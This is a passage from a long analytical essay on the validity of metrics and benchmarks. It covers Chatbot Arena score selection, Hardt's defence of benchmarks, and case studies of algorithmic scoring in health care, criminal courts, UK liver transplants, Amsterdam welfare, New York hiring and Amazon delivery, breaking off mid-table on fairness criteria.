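Developers may check validity so rarely because other things earn more credit. Abeba Birhane and colleagues studied which values researchers appeal to in machine learning papers to justify their work. Birhane's thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), describes how they took 100 of the most cited papers from two leading conferences in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, and labelled the values in more than 3,500 sentences. Two people labelled 40% of the papers, with an agreement of 0.61.

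Performance was the most common value. It appeared in 87% of the papers, according to *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022), which takes the figure from an early version of the study. Efficiency, generalisation and novelty were also common. *Metaethical Perspectives* describes a feedback loop in which praise for performance leads later researchers to pursue it too.

The count shows that a good score was the usual reason for calling work valuable, but not that the field substitutes scores for truth or justice. A researcher who reports higher accuracy is not necessarily claiming that a system is truthful or fair. Highly cited papers may also differ from ordinary ones.

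Later work suggests a wider range of values across computer science. For *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025), three researchers read 100 abstracts and identified ten popular values. They include performance and efficiency, but also societal implications and a category for fairness, bias, privacy and ethics. A value can be on the list without being as common as performance.

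In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) observe that developers now compare models mainly in press releases and company blogs rather than in papers, and that companies choose which benchmarks to highlight there.

### Publishing only the best score

Companies may also be able to choose among scores on a single benchmark. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) investigated this on Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. On this kind of scale, a 50-point lead means winning about 57% of non-tied votes.

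Singh and colleagues found that some companies tested many private versions of a model and published a score only for the one they released. Meta tested 27 before releasing its Llama 4 models. Picking the version with the best score can raise the published score through luck alone. If 27 identical models each get a score with a standard error of 10 points, the best score will be about 20 points too high on average.

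To test this on the real site, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The researchers also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine models ranked between those.

LMArena, which runs the site, disputes much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It says the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the gap between them is ordinary noise. That is true, but when someone chooses the highest of several scores, it is likely to be one that noise has raised.

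LMArena's better reply is that the gain in score doesn't last, because people keep voting after the release. If a score is 20 points too high after 3,000 votes, 27,000 new votes would reduce the excess to about 2 points. LMArena estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. In the main text of their paper, Singh and colleagues estimate it at about 50 points for 20 versions, but they use a simulation in which the versions differ in quality. LMArena objects that the researchers chose the size of those differences arbitrarily.

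Collecting new votes removes the effect of luck on a version's score, but not the effect of real differences between versions. LMArena sees no harm in this because it thinks a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. But the chosen version is the one Arena voters like best, and in the experiments on human approval, people sometimes preferred less accurate answers. A company that tests 27 versions can also beat a slightly better rival that tests only one.

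Singh and colleagues also tested whether developers could raise a model's Arena ranking by training it on Arena data. They increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0 to 70% while keeping the total amount of data fixed. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test that closely tracks Arena rankings, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the result may not hold for human voters.

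Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena. LMArena says any company may test as many versions as its capacity allows, and that it published its policy in March 2024. It promised to state the rule more clearly and, if a company had tested more than 10 versions at once, to mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in. The blogger Simon Willison complained that the site's first response, on social media, did not address the central point about picking the best score.

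### The case for benchmarks

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt defends benchmarks, though he accepts nearly all the usual criticisms of them. He calls them "the mistake that made machine learning", according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). He makes his case in a book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), and in an essay of the same name for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems.

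Hardt's main example is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs on which researchers competed for nearly a decade. The competition accompanied the main advances in computer vision, although by the textbook rules it should have failed, because everybody could see the test data and adjust their models to it. Hardt concedes that this is hindsight. Nobody can rerun the decade without ImageNet to see how much of the progress faster computers and more data would have produced anyway.

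A model's accuracy on ImageNet is a poor guide to its accuracy on other photographs, but models usually rank in the same order on both. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot to be as different from ImageNet as possible in everything but size. When they trained the best-known ImageNet designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

Stable rankings help a researcher decide which method to develop further. They help less with deciding whether to use a system at all, since the best of ten models may still be wrong too often for a hospital. Likewise, ranking hiring tools by bias would not show that the least biased one was fair enough to use.

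The results from Desai and colleagues also limit the argument. Capability benchmarks ranked models similarly, as Hardt would expect, but bias and refusal benchmarks often didn't. When tests with different names rank models in the same order, the ranking is more trustworthy, but there is less reason to think each test measures the distinct ability it is named after.

Hardt himself thinks the defence is weaker for language models than for ImageNet. One reason is that nobody outside a company knows what its model was trained on, so a worse model may rank higher because its training included more material like the test. He suggests training every model on the same test-like material before comparing them.

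Another reason is that many benchmarks now combine several tasks into one ranking. Suppose a benchmark ranks two models, A and B, by their average place on three tasks. A beats B on the first two tasks and loses on the third, so A ranks first. Two weaker models, C and D, then enter. They come last on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third. This lowers A's average place from 1.33 to 2, while B's stays at 1.67, so B now ranks above A even though neither model has changed.

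| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, before C and D enter | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.33 |
| B, before C and D enter | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |
| A, after C and D enter | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.00 |
| B, after C and D enter | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |

B now beats A overall, although neither has changed. Hardt compares this to problems in voting systems that no counting method entirely avoids.

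People may no longer be able to judge the best models' answers. Other models can act as judges, but they tend to favour their own answers. Statisticians can correct for this with a few human judgements. But Hardt reports that when the model being judged is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human judgements would.

### From a score to a conclusion

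The critics and Hardt can both be right if they are drawing different conclusions from the same scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, develop this idea. A score supports a conclusion only together with further assumptions, and a bolder conclusion needs more of them. They set out conditions that would be enough for each step:

| Step | What it concludes | What has to be true |
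|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The model will do as well on new cases of the same kind | The test data are independent of the model, randomly drawn and numerous enough |
| Extrapolation | It will do as well on other benchmarks for the task | Results hold up across related problems, data and metrics |
| Conceptualisation | It will do as well at the task itself | The problem, data and metric all reflect the task |
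| Decision | People should act on its scores | The decision rule reflects what is useful, is fair across groups and does no wider harm |

ImageNet meets some of these conditions. When researchers collected new photographs by the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking did not change. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which models are better at classifying images, but not about how often those models will be wrong.

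They also find faults in how ImageNet represents its task. Each photograph has one official label, although about 20% could reasonably have several. To allow for this, the competition counted a model as correct if any of its five guesses matched the official label. A model could therefore get full marks for labelling a miniature schnauzer as a miniature schnauzer, a tiger, a pirate, a shovel and a fan, but none for labelling a photograph of a dog in a street with two similar breeds and a street sign.

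In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, researchers submitted 160 models that used a 15-year survey of more than 4,200 families to predict how teenagers' lives would turn out. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best scores were 0.23 for whether a household suffered material hardship and 0.03 for whether someone was laid off. These low scores would show that such outcomes cannot be predicted only if there were enough data, the models were varied enough and the survey had asked about everything relevant.

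A company would have to take the same steps to get from a BBQ score of 95% to the claim that its model can screen job applicants justly. It could test the first step with new questions about gyms and similar scenes. The second already looks doubtful, because bias benchmarks agree poorly with one another. For the third, the company would have to show that avoiding stereotypes in short puzzles reflects how the model treats real applications. To call the screening just, somebody would also have to decide what the employer owes the applicants it rejects.

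## Cases from health care, courts, welfare, hiring and commerce

A hospital, court or city that acts on a score takes all four of these steps at once. Outsiders can sometimes compare the score with what happened to people, as they did in six well-known cases.

| Case | What people wanted | What stood in for it |
|---|---|---|
| US health care | Extra help for the patients who need it most | Predicted medical costs |
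| US criminal courts | Knowing who will commit another crime | Predicted re-arrest |
| UK liver transplants | The most life gained from each donated liver | Predicted survival over five years |
| Amsterdam welfare | Fewer needless investigations, fairly spread | Past investigators' judgements and one fairness criterion |
| New York City hiring | Hiring tools that do not discriminate | Published ratios of selection rates |
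| Amazon deliveries | Fast delivery for as many customers as possible | Paying members near a warehouse |

### Health care: cost in place of need

Many American health systems offer extra nursing and easier access to appointments to patients with complex needs. Because these programmes are expensive, they use commercial software to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared one widely used tool's scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital.

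The hospital automatically put forward patients whose scores were in the top 3%. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

The tool did not use race, and it was good at its official task of predicting the next year's medical costs. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients, so an auditor who checked the tool's calibration against recorded costs would have found almost nothing wrong. But Black patients' care cost about $1,801 less a year than that of white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poverty, distrust of the health system and bias among doctors.

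The researchers then trained new models on the same kind of data, changing only the target variable. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample.

| Target variable | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs the top 3% account for |
|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group but made the model worse at predicting costs. Newspapers more often quote a larger change, from 17.7% to 46.5%, which comes from a different calculation. That calculation replaces healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the last patients on each side are equally ill. It measures the size of the bias, not what a model with a better target would achieve.

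The manufacturer accepted the finding. According to *Common healthcare algorithm biased* in Becker's Hospital Review, the company repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess to 7,758. Eight large insurers and two hospitals declined to comment to Scientific American for *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*.

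The improved target was an experiment, so it does not show what hospitals now use. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) included Optum's ImpactPro, the tool that press reports had identified, among systems still in use. Hospitals can look for the problem without much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a 2025 study, describes a method that picked out the least biased of three targets using the records of 1,024 patients.

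### Courts: re-arrest in place of crime

COMPAS gives American judges a score for how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked whether police had arrested them again within two years. They counted both medium and high scores as predictions of reoffending.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
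|---|---|---|
| Not re-arrested, but scored medium or high | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Re-arrested, but scored low | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Scored medium or high, and later re-arrested | 63.0% | 59.1% |

ProPublica based its charge of bias on the first two rows. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, cited the third in reply, arguing that a given score meant about the same thing for both races. Both sides calculated their figures correctly. Chouldechova's identity implies that the company could not have equalised all three rows, because police re-arrested 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white ones.

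The data had a flaw that neither side noticed at the time. In 2019 the economist Matias Barenstein found that ProPublica had kept people whose COMPAS scores were too recent for a full two years of follow-up if police had re-arrested them, but left them out if not. Its data therefore contained too many re-arrests. Correcting this lowers the overall re-arrest rate from about 45% to 36%. The figures in the third row also fall, while those in the first two rows hardly change.

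A more serious problem is that all three rows count arrests, not crimes. Wang and colleagues point out that police watch Black neighbourhoods more closely, so re-arrest probably exaggerates the risk from Black defendants. If so, scores with equal predictive value for arrests have unequal predictive value for crimes, and the developer's defence is weaker than it looks, though arrest records alone cannot show by how much.

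A model can get better at predicting a proxy, such as arrest, while getting worse at predicting what the proxy stands for, such as crime. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) shows how this happens when developers add information that helps to predict only the proxy. Suppose police patrol one district heavily, although its residents commit no more crimes than anyone else. A defendant's address then helps to predict arrest, so adding it raises the model's measured accuracy. But it also raises the risk scores of people in that district, which makes the model a poorer guide to crime.

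COMPAS was not especially accurate at predicting re-arrest either. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid in which people with little or no expertise in criminal justice were as accurate as COMPAS. A formula with two inputs was nearly as accurate, although COMPAS could use 137. Courts have mostly kept the tool. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS scores in sentencing, provided that the score did not decide the sentence and came with written warnings about its limits.

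### Liver transplants: five years in place of a lifetime

In March 2018 the United Kingdom began to offer most livers from brain-dead donors to named patients on a national list. A formula calculates each patient's Transplant Benefit Score, which is roughly how much longer the patient would live with the liver than without it. The formula counts only the first five years after a transplant, because the developers lacked good data beyond that. Counting later years ought to favour the young, who have more years to gain.

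Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, explain what the limit does. About 85% of patients survive five years after a transplant, so nearly everyone's predicted survival with a new liver is about 4.5 years out of five. The scores therefore depend mostly on how soon a patient would die without one, and younger patients tend to hold out longer. With invented but plausible numbers:

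| | Patient aged 30 | Patient aged 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Years lived with a transplant, counting only the first five | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Years lived without one, counting only the first five | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Score | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Years gained over a whole lifetime | 31 | 13 |

The older patient gets the liver, though the younger one would gain more than twice as many years. A patient group warned of this outcome in 2015, three years before the scheme began.

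The problem became widely known in November 2023, when the Financial Times reported the case of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient who had discovered the score by accident. No doctor could override it, and she could not appeal. The newspaper quoted a liver specialist who said that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority however ill they were. NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, replied that this was wrong, saying that over three years 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers because they had the highest score and another 285 had received them by other routes. Those figures disprove the specialist's claim as worded, but they don't show that younger patients had a fair chance, because they don't include how many were waiting. TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm* cites a BBC report that younger patients were waiting 156 days longer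 on average than patients over 60.

The formula also wrongly predicted that patients with liver cancer would live longer without a transplant than otherwise similar patients who did not have cancer. For three years, cancer patients rarely received livers through the score. The developers had fitted separate models to the two groups, and nobody noticed the error until researchers simulated a whole population of patients. The operator revised the formula in October 2022 but kept the five-year limit.

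Still, the scheme has probably saved lives. The operator's own evaluation, *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), found that deaths on the waiting list fell in the first two years and survival after transplant did not worsen. More livers went to older patients and fewer to younger ones, and death rates became about equal across ages. Later figures are less clear. Between 6% and 12% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, depending on the year they joined, compared with 10% to 11% before the scheme (NHS Blood and Transplant, *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, 2025). Narayanan and colleagues suspect that any gain came from better estimates of need and from sharing livers nationally, not from predicting benefit.

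Someone who thinks all patients on a waiting list should face the same risk of death might welcome the equal death rates. But the operator justified the score by the years of life it would gain, and by that standard the five-year limit is a validity gap. Longer records would help close the gap, but they would not settle whether years of life are the right thing to count, or whether it matters that younger patients were more often born with their disease.

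The scheme was still running in late 2025. PSC Support, a charity for people with a liver disease that often affects young people, asked the operator to give more weight to years beyond the first five in its *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025). An official review has since recommended changes, and according to a late-2025 note from NHS Blood and Transplant, its statisticians were still helping to evaluate and implement them.

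### Welfare: a fraud model that changed its bias

An algorithm contributed to a national scandal in which the Dutch government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of child care benefit fraud, and the cabinet resigned. Amsterdam's officials knew this history, so they set out to build a fair model, called Smart Check, to decide which welfare applications investigators should examine. In 2025 Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw published an investigation of Smart Check. The city had shared its code with the journalists and run their tests on its own data.

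The aim was to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of them. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a reprint of the MIT Technology Review article, reports that the city took precautions by choosing a type of model whose reasoning people can inspect, leaving out gender, nationality and age, and consulting outside experts. The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. A council of welfare recipients and advocates objected throughout, arguing that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

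The first version treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants very differently, although the direction of the difference depended on the measure. These are the figures in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
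| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city adopted the second row as its fairness criterion because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly across groups. On that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to face one. This made the disparity look smaller than it was among people with nothing to investigate, where non-Dutch applicants were 70% more likely to be flagged.

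Officials corrected the model by changing how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that had deserved investigation, they gave less weight to applicants with non-Western nationalities and more to those with Western ones. They did the reverse among applications that had not deserved it. Afterwards the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. But the gap in the last row of the table grew, and so did the gap between parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked.

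The city then tested the corrected model on almost 1,600 live applications in 2023. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better than they were at finding applications that deserved a closer look. Bias also returned in the opposite direction, with the model now wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch applicants, and women 22% more often than men.

Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra flags to a threshold that was too low. More than half the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A higher threshold would have fixed that. The reversed bias is harder to explain, though some of it may be chance. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of applicants and half the applicants were women, a gap of 22% between the sexes would arise by chance about one time in ten. Even so, the city could not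 assume that a correction that had worked on past applications would work on new ones.

The alderman responsible stopped the pilot in November 2023, and Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the project to the autumn of 2024. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants. Some of the team had wanted another year to improve the model. *Researchworthiness*, the Algorithm Register's official public entry for Smart Check, now lists the model as "out of use". In September 2025 it still carried the city's earlier statement that the model treats groups more equally than caseworkers do on almost every sensitive characteristic.

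### Hiring: a published ratio

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. Employers that use an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year and must publish the results. The main figure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply.

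For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audits and 13 of the notices that the law requires employers to give candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that replace human discretion or substantially assist it. Each employer decides whether its own tool is covered, and one that says its recruiters make the real decisions need not publish an audit. When an employer publishes no audit, outsiders can't tell whether it has no such tool or is hiding a bad result.

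The city has not found out either. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city department responsible for enforcing the law had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The department relied on complaints from the public, but three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department.

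Even full compliance would not show whether the tools work. Narayanan's hiring lottery would easily pass this audit, because its impact ratios would be close to 1 for every large group. Federal guidelines from 1978 call for employers to show that a selection method is valid, meaning that it predicts job performance, but mainly when the method selects some groups much less often than others. This requirement would therefore usually not apply to a useless tool that selects all groups at similar rates.

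Some vendors do publish evidence of validity. Wang and colleagues report figures from HireVue, which sells automated assessments of candidates. Its models ranked a person who later did well on the employer's measure above one who did not between 68% and 81% of the time, where guessing would achieve 50%. But the measures are things like sales or staying for a year, and HireVue trains its models on people the employer has already hired, who may differ from those who apply. A candidate turned away for a poor reason could not discover this from either the ratio or these percentages.

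### Commerce: delivery where the customers are

The last case does not depend on a faulty measurement. In April 2016 David Ingold and Spencer Soper of Bloomberg compared census data with a map of the areas where Amazon offered same-day delivery to Prime members, who pay an annual fee. In Atlanta, Chicago, Dallas and Washington, Black residents were about half as likely as white residents to live in an area with the service. In Boston, Amazon served the neighbourhoods on every side of Roxbury, a mainly Black district, but not Roxbury itself.

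Amazon replied that race played no part in its decisions and that it chose areas by the number of Prime members, the distance to a warehouse and whether carriers could reach them in time. Nobody has shown that this was untrue, and those criteria would be enough to explain the maps. In a segregated city, a rule that picks areas with many well-off customers near a suburban warehouse will tend to leave out poor Black districts, even if the company never looks at anyone's race.

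Amazon's figures on members and distances may have been accurate, so better data would not necessarily have changed the result. The dispute was over whether efficiency justified the delivery map. A shop can reasonably decline to deliver where it would lose money, and slow delivery is a much smaller harm than jail. But members in Roxbury paid the same fee as their neighbours. After politicians complained, Amazon promised within weeks to fill the gaps in every city where it offered the service. It could evidently afford the extra routes, although they may have become worthwhile only because of the bad publicity.

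A similar dispute arose in December 2024, when the Attorney General of the District of Columbia sued Amazon. He accuses the company of secretly excluding two mainly Black postcode areas from its fastest deliveries since 2022 while charging members there the full price. Amazon says it acted to protect its drivers after attacks on them. The Attorney General claims only that Amazon misled the customers it left out, not that it must deliver everywhere at the same speed.

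### The argument against predictive optimization

Wang and colleagues think failures like these are inherent in "predictive optimization", their term for using machine learning to predict future outcomes for individual people and then making decisions about those people based on the predictions. COMPAS fits this definition, but Amazon's map does not because it concerned areas rather than individuals. Software that only applies an existing benefits rule is also excluded.

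The researchers collected 47 possible examples from news reports, research papers and data science competitions. They chose eight for close study, picking systems that were in use, well documented, widespread and important in people's lives. Then they looked for evidence of seven flaws in each.

| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | A pupil likely to drop out may only be moving to another city, so extra help would be wasted |
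| The target differs from the construct | Students' ratings stand in for how well a tutor teaches |
| The system meets people unlike those in its training data | A court tool leads to needless detention in places where violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common |
| Some outcomes are hard to predict | A hospital tool for detecting sepsis did far worse in an outside study than its maker had claimed |
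| Performance differs between groups | COMPAS had unequal false positive rates |
| People cannot effectively challenge the result | Defendants could not correct errors in the criminal records that COMPAS used |
| People adapt to the score | A proposed kidney score would have favoured patients whose kidneys failed young, giving them less reason to look after their kidneys |

Wang and colleagues found some evidence of every flaw in every system. They argue that the case for these systems' legitimacy rests on what developers promise, usually accuracy, fairness and efficiency. The public accepts the systems because of those promises, so a system's power is illegitimate if it doesn't meet them. Since the flaws arise from ordinary steps in building a model, they expect them in new systems too. They conclude that predictive optimization is "presumptively illegitimate", and that developers should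 have to answer each objection before they deploy a system, instead of leaving outsiders to prove harm afterwards.

The presumption is weaker for a travel agency predicting who wants a holiday than for a court predicting who will commit a crime, because the stakes are lower and people can go elsewhere. Wang and colleagues also suggest replacements, such as simple published rules or a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. They accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including having no system, would do serious harm.

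Their evidence is weaker than the full table suggests. Of the 56 combinations of flaw and system, 34 rest on partial or circumstantial evidence, such as a study of a similar product or their own reasoning. They attribute this mostly to companies' secrecy, which is probably right. Secrecy is a reason to demand evidence from the company, but it doesn't show that the flaw exists. A developer could also escape the argument from broken promises by promising less, for example by advertising a tool as slightly better than guessing and unequal in its errors. That description might be honest, but the tool could still be unfit to decide who goes to jail.

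Developers should still go first, despite both objections. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias in the health tool only because they had its inputs, its target and patients' records, which outsiders rarely get. A developer can usually run the same check before selling a tool.

### Would people decide better?

People also make biased and inaccurate decisions. Amsterdam offers unusually good evidence of this because the city tested its caseworkers as well as its model, Smart Check. The caseworkers wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often than others, and the city went back to relying on them when it dropped Smart Check. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant quoted by the Pulitzer Center, asks why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human agents. A member of the council that had opposed Smart Check agreed that the old process discriminated and said the council had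 always thought so.

Doctors in the health study corrected little of the tool's bias. The hospital asked them to consider any patient who scored above the 55th percentile, so they could have put forward sick patients whom the tool had ranked too low. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing the patients with the most predicted illnesses, whatever their original score, would have made it 29.2%. In this hospital, a model with a better target would have corrected the bias much more than human review did.

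The strongest evidence for algorithms comes from bail decisions. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on several years of New York City cases to predict who would fail to appear in court, the risk judges were supposed to consider under state law. In simulations, the model could have cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% without more failures to appear. Nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, so the researchers estimated it from differences between strict and lenient judges. These gains also depend on judges following the model, which they often do not do.

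The results of these comparisons are mixed. Untrained people did as well as COMPAS, and Amsterdam's model did no better than its caseworkers. The results also depend on the target, since a judge who looks worse at predicting missed court dates may have been weighing something else, such as a defendant's children. Wang and colleagues argue that people also have the advantage of being able to discuss their values as they make decisions, whereas a model applies one fixed view of fairness to everyone.

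Average accuracy also doesn't measure how errors are distributed among people. Suppose each of ten employers wrongly rejects a good applicant 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is about one in ten million. If all ten use the same tool, with the same error rate, the chance is 20%, because they all make the same decision. The tool could be somewhat more accurate than any of the recruiters it replaced and still leave far more good applicants rejected by every employer.

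There may also be alternatives to both the model and the old process. Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, a 2026 interview with the researcher Hilde Weerts, includes the suggestion that governments concentrate on preventing fraud. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam, asked why the city didn't build a model to find people who were entitled to welfare but had never applied. Such a model would also make errors, but wrongly offering someone help does much less harm than wrongly investigating them.

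### What cases cannot show

Cases like these do not show how often metrics fail, because journalists investigate scandals, researchers publish surprising results, and hardly anyone writes about a scoring system that works. Wang and colleagues drew part of their sample from newspaper articles and then chose systems with serious consequences, so their finding that all eight had flaws is weak evidence of how common flaws are in ordinary systems.

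Selection also distorts the record in the opposite direction, because known failures include too many careful operators and too few secretive ones. Amsterdam's failure is famous partly because the city tested its model, kept the results and handed them over. A city that had never checked for bias would have had nothing to disclose. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its fraud model flagged vulnerable groups too often, and journalists had to fight for a long time to get the records that showed it did. Nobody can say which of the two distortions is larger.

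Most cases also do not isolate the cause. Britain began sharing livers nationally when it introduced its liver score, so nobody can be sure how many of the lives saved were due to the score. Obermeyer and colleagues could isolate the cause better because they changed only the model's target when they retrained it. To learn how common such failures are, researchers would need to draw systems at random from a complete register and test each against the outcome its operator claims to care about. A register alone would not be enough, since Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch one records what the city hoped the model would do but not what the pilot found.

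## Frameworks that start from values, duties and procedures

An institution that has relied on a misleading metric can look for a better one, as the researchers did when they replaced cost with illness in the health tool. It can also change which decisions it bases on metrics. Most proposals for replacing a single metric combine both approaches, and few have been properly tested.

### More metrics, and people to question them

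Thomas and Uminsky want developers to keep metrics but rely less on any one of them. They recommend using several metrics, gathering accounts in people's own words, and giving a say to the people the system will affect most. Suppose a technology company wants to know whether it treats staff from under-represented groups well. Its hiring rate is a very limited guide, so it should also look at promotion, retention, share ownership and the number of harassment victims who have signed non-disclosure agreements, without combining these into one score. It should also listen to employees, because nobody can design a metric for an unforeseen problem, and involve them in choosing the metrics from the start.

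A slate of metrics is also harder to game than a single one. The law firm Clifford Chance used to base bonuses on billable hours, then switched to seven criteria that included quality of work, mentoring and contribution to the community. This shows that an organisation can use several criteria, but Thomas and Uminsky give no evidence of whether the firm's work improved.

Using several metrics helps only if they fail in different ways. Google once treated hours spent watching YouTube as a sign that viewers were happy with it. According to Guillaume Chaslot, a former engineer there, this rewarded conspiracy theories, because viewers who think the rest of the media is lying watch more YouTube. Adding clicks and return visits would not have exposed the problem, since a convinced viewer also clicks more and returns more often.

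The effect of a shared fault is easy to calculate. Suppose each of *n* metrics has an error with variance 1, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The error of their average then has variance

(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*

With ten metrics, this is 0.1 if the errors are unrelated and 0.55 if ρ is 0.5. In the second case, adding more metrics can never bring it below 0.5. Thomas and Uminsky would not average the metrics, but a manager looking at ten rising lines on a chart can make the same mistake.

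Interviews can reveal what all the metrics miss, for example by asking viewers' families what has changed at home. But a company can choose whom to listen to, which is one reason to involve outsiders. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues argue that policies on algorithms have neglected a lesson from other fields, where effective oversight depends on third parties. Amsterdam's experience supports this argument, since it took journalists to report that the city's correction to its welfare model had widened a gap between parents and other applicants.

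Audits can have the same problem, however. New York's auditors of hiring tools calculate the ratio that the law requires, so a useless tool can pass. *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* accepts that auditors need metrics, because companies want to demonstrate improvement and judgements need a baseline, but calls their use "not unproblematic". *Building less-flawed metrics* goes further and holds that metrics cannot effectively address some problems. An auditor who may choose what to examine is therefore more useful than one who fills in a form.

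### Deriving a fairness criterion from a theory of justice

Someone still has to decide which fairness criterion to audit. Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, break that decision into four questions:

1. How much does each outcome help or harm the person concerned? This is the person's utility, *U*.
2. Which groups should we compare?
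3. What could justify giving one person more than another? Need, merit and risk are possible answers. The paper calls this the claim differentiator, *J*.
4. What pattern should the benefits follow?

If the answer to the last question is equality, the criterion is

E(*U* ∣ *J* = *j*, group 1) = E(*U* ∣ *J* = *j*, group 2)

where E means the average. In other words, people with equal claims should do equally well on average, whichever group they belong to.

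The usual fairness criteria are special cases of this formula. A bank that adopts equal opportunity, for instance, compares only the people who would repay. This choice rests on four assumptions, and few banks would defend them all: that a loan is worth the same to everyone, that only people who would repay have any claim to one, that what happens to those who default is irrelevant, and that equality is the right pattern even if achieving it leaves everybody worse off.

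*A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (2022) lists equality as one of the four patterns most widely discussed in political philosophy. These patterns can recommend different policies. Suppose policy P gives two groups average benefits of 4 and 4, policy Q gives 6 and 8, and policy R gives 5 and 12.

| Pattern | Rule | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarianism | Make the groups as equal as possible | P |
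| Maximin | Do the best for the worst-off group | Q |
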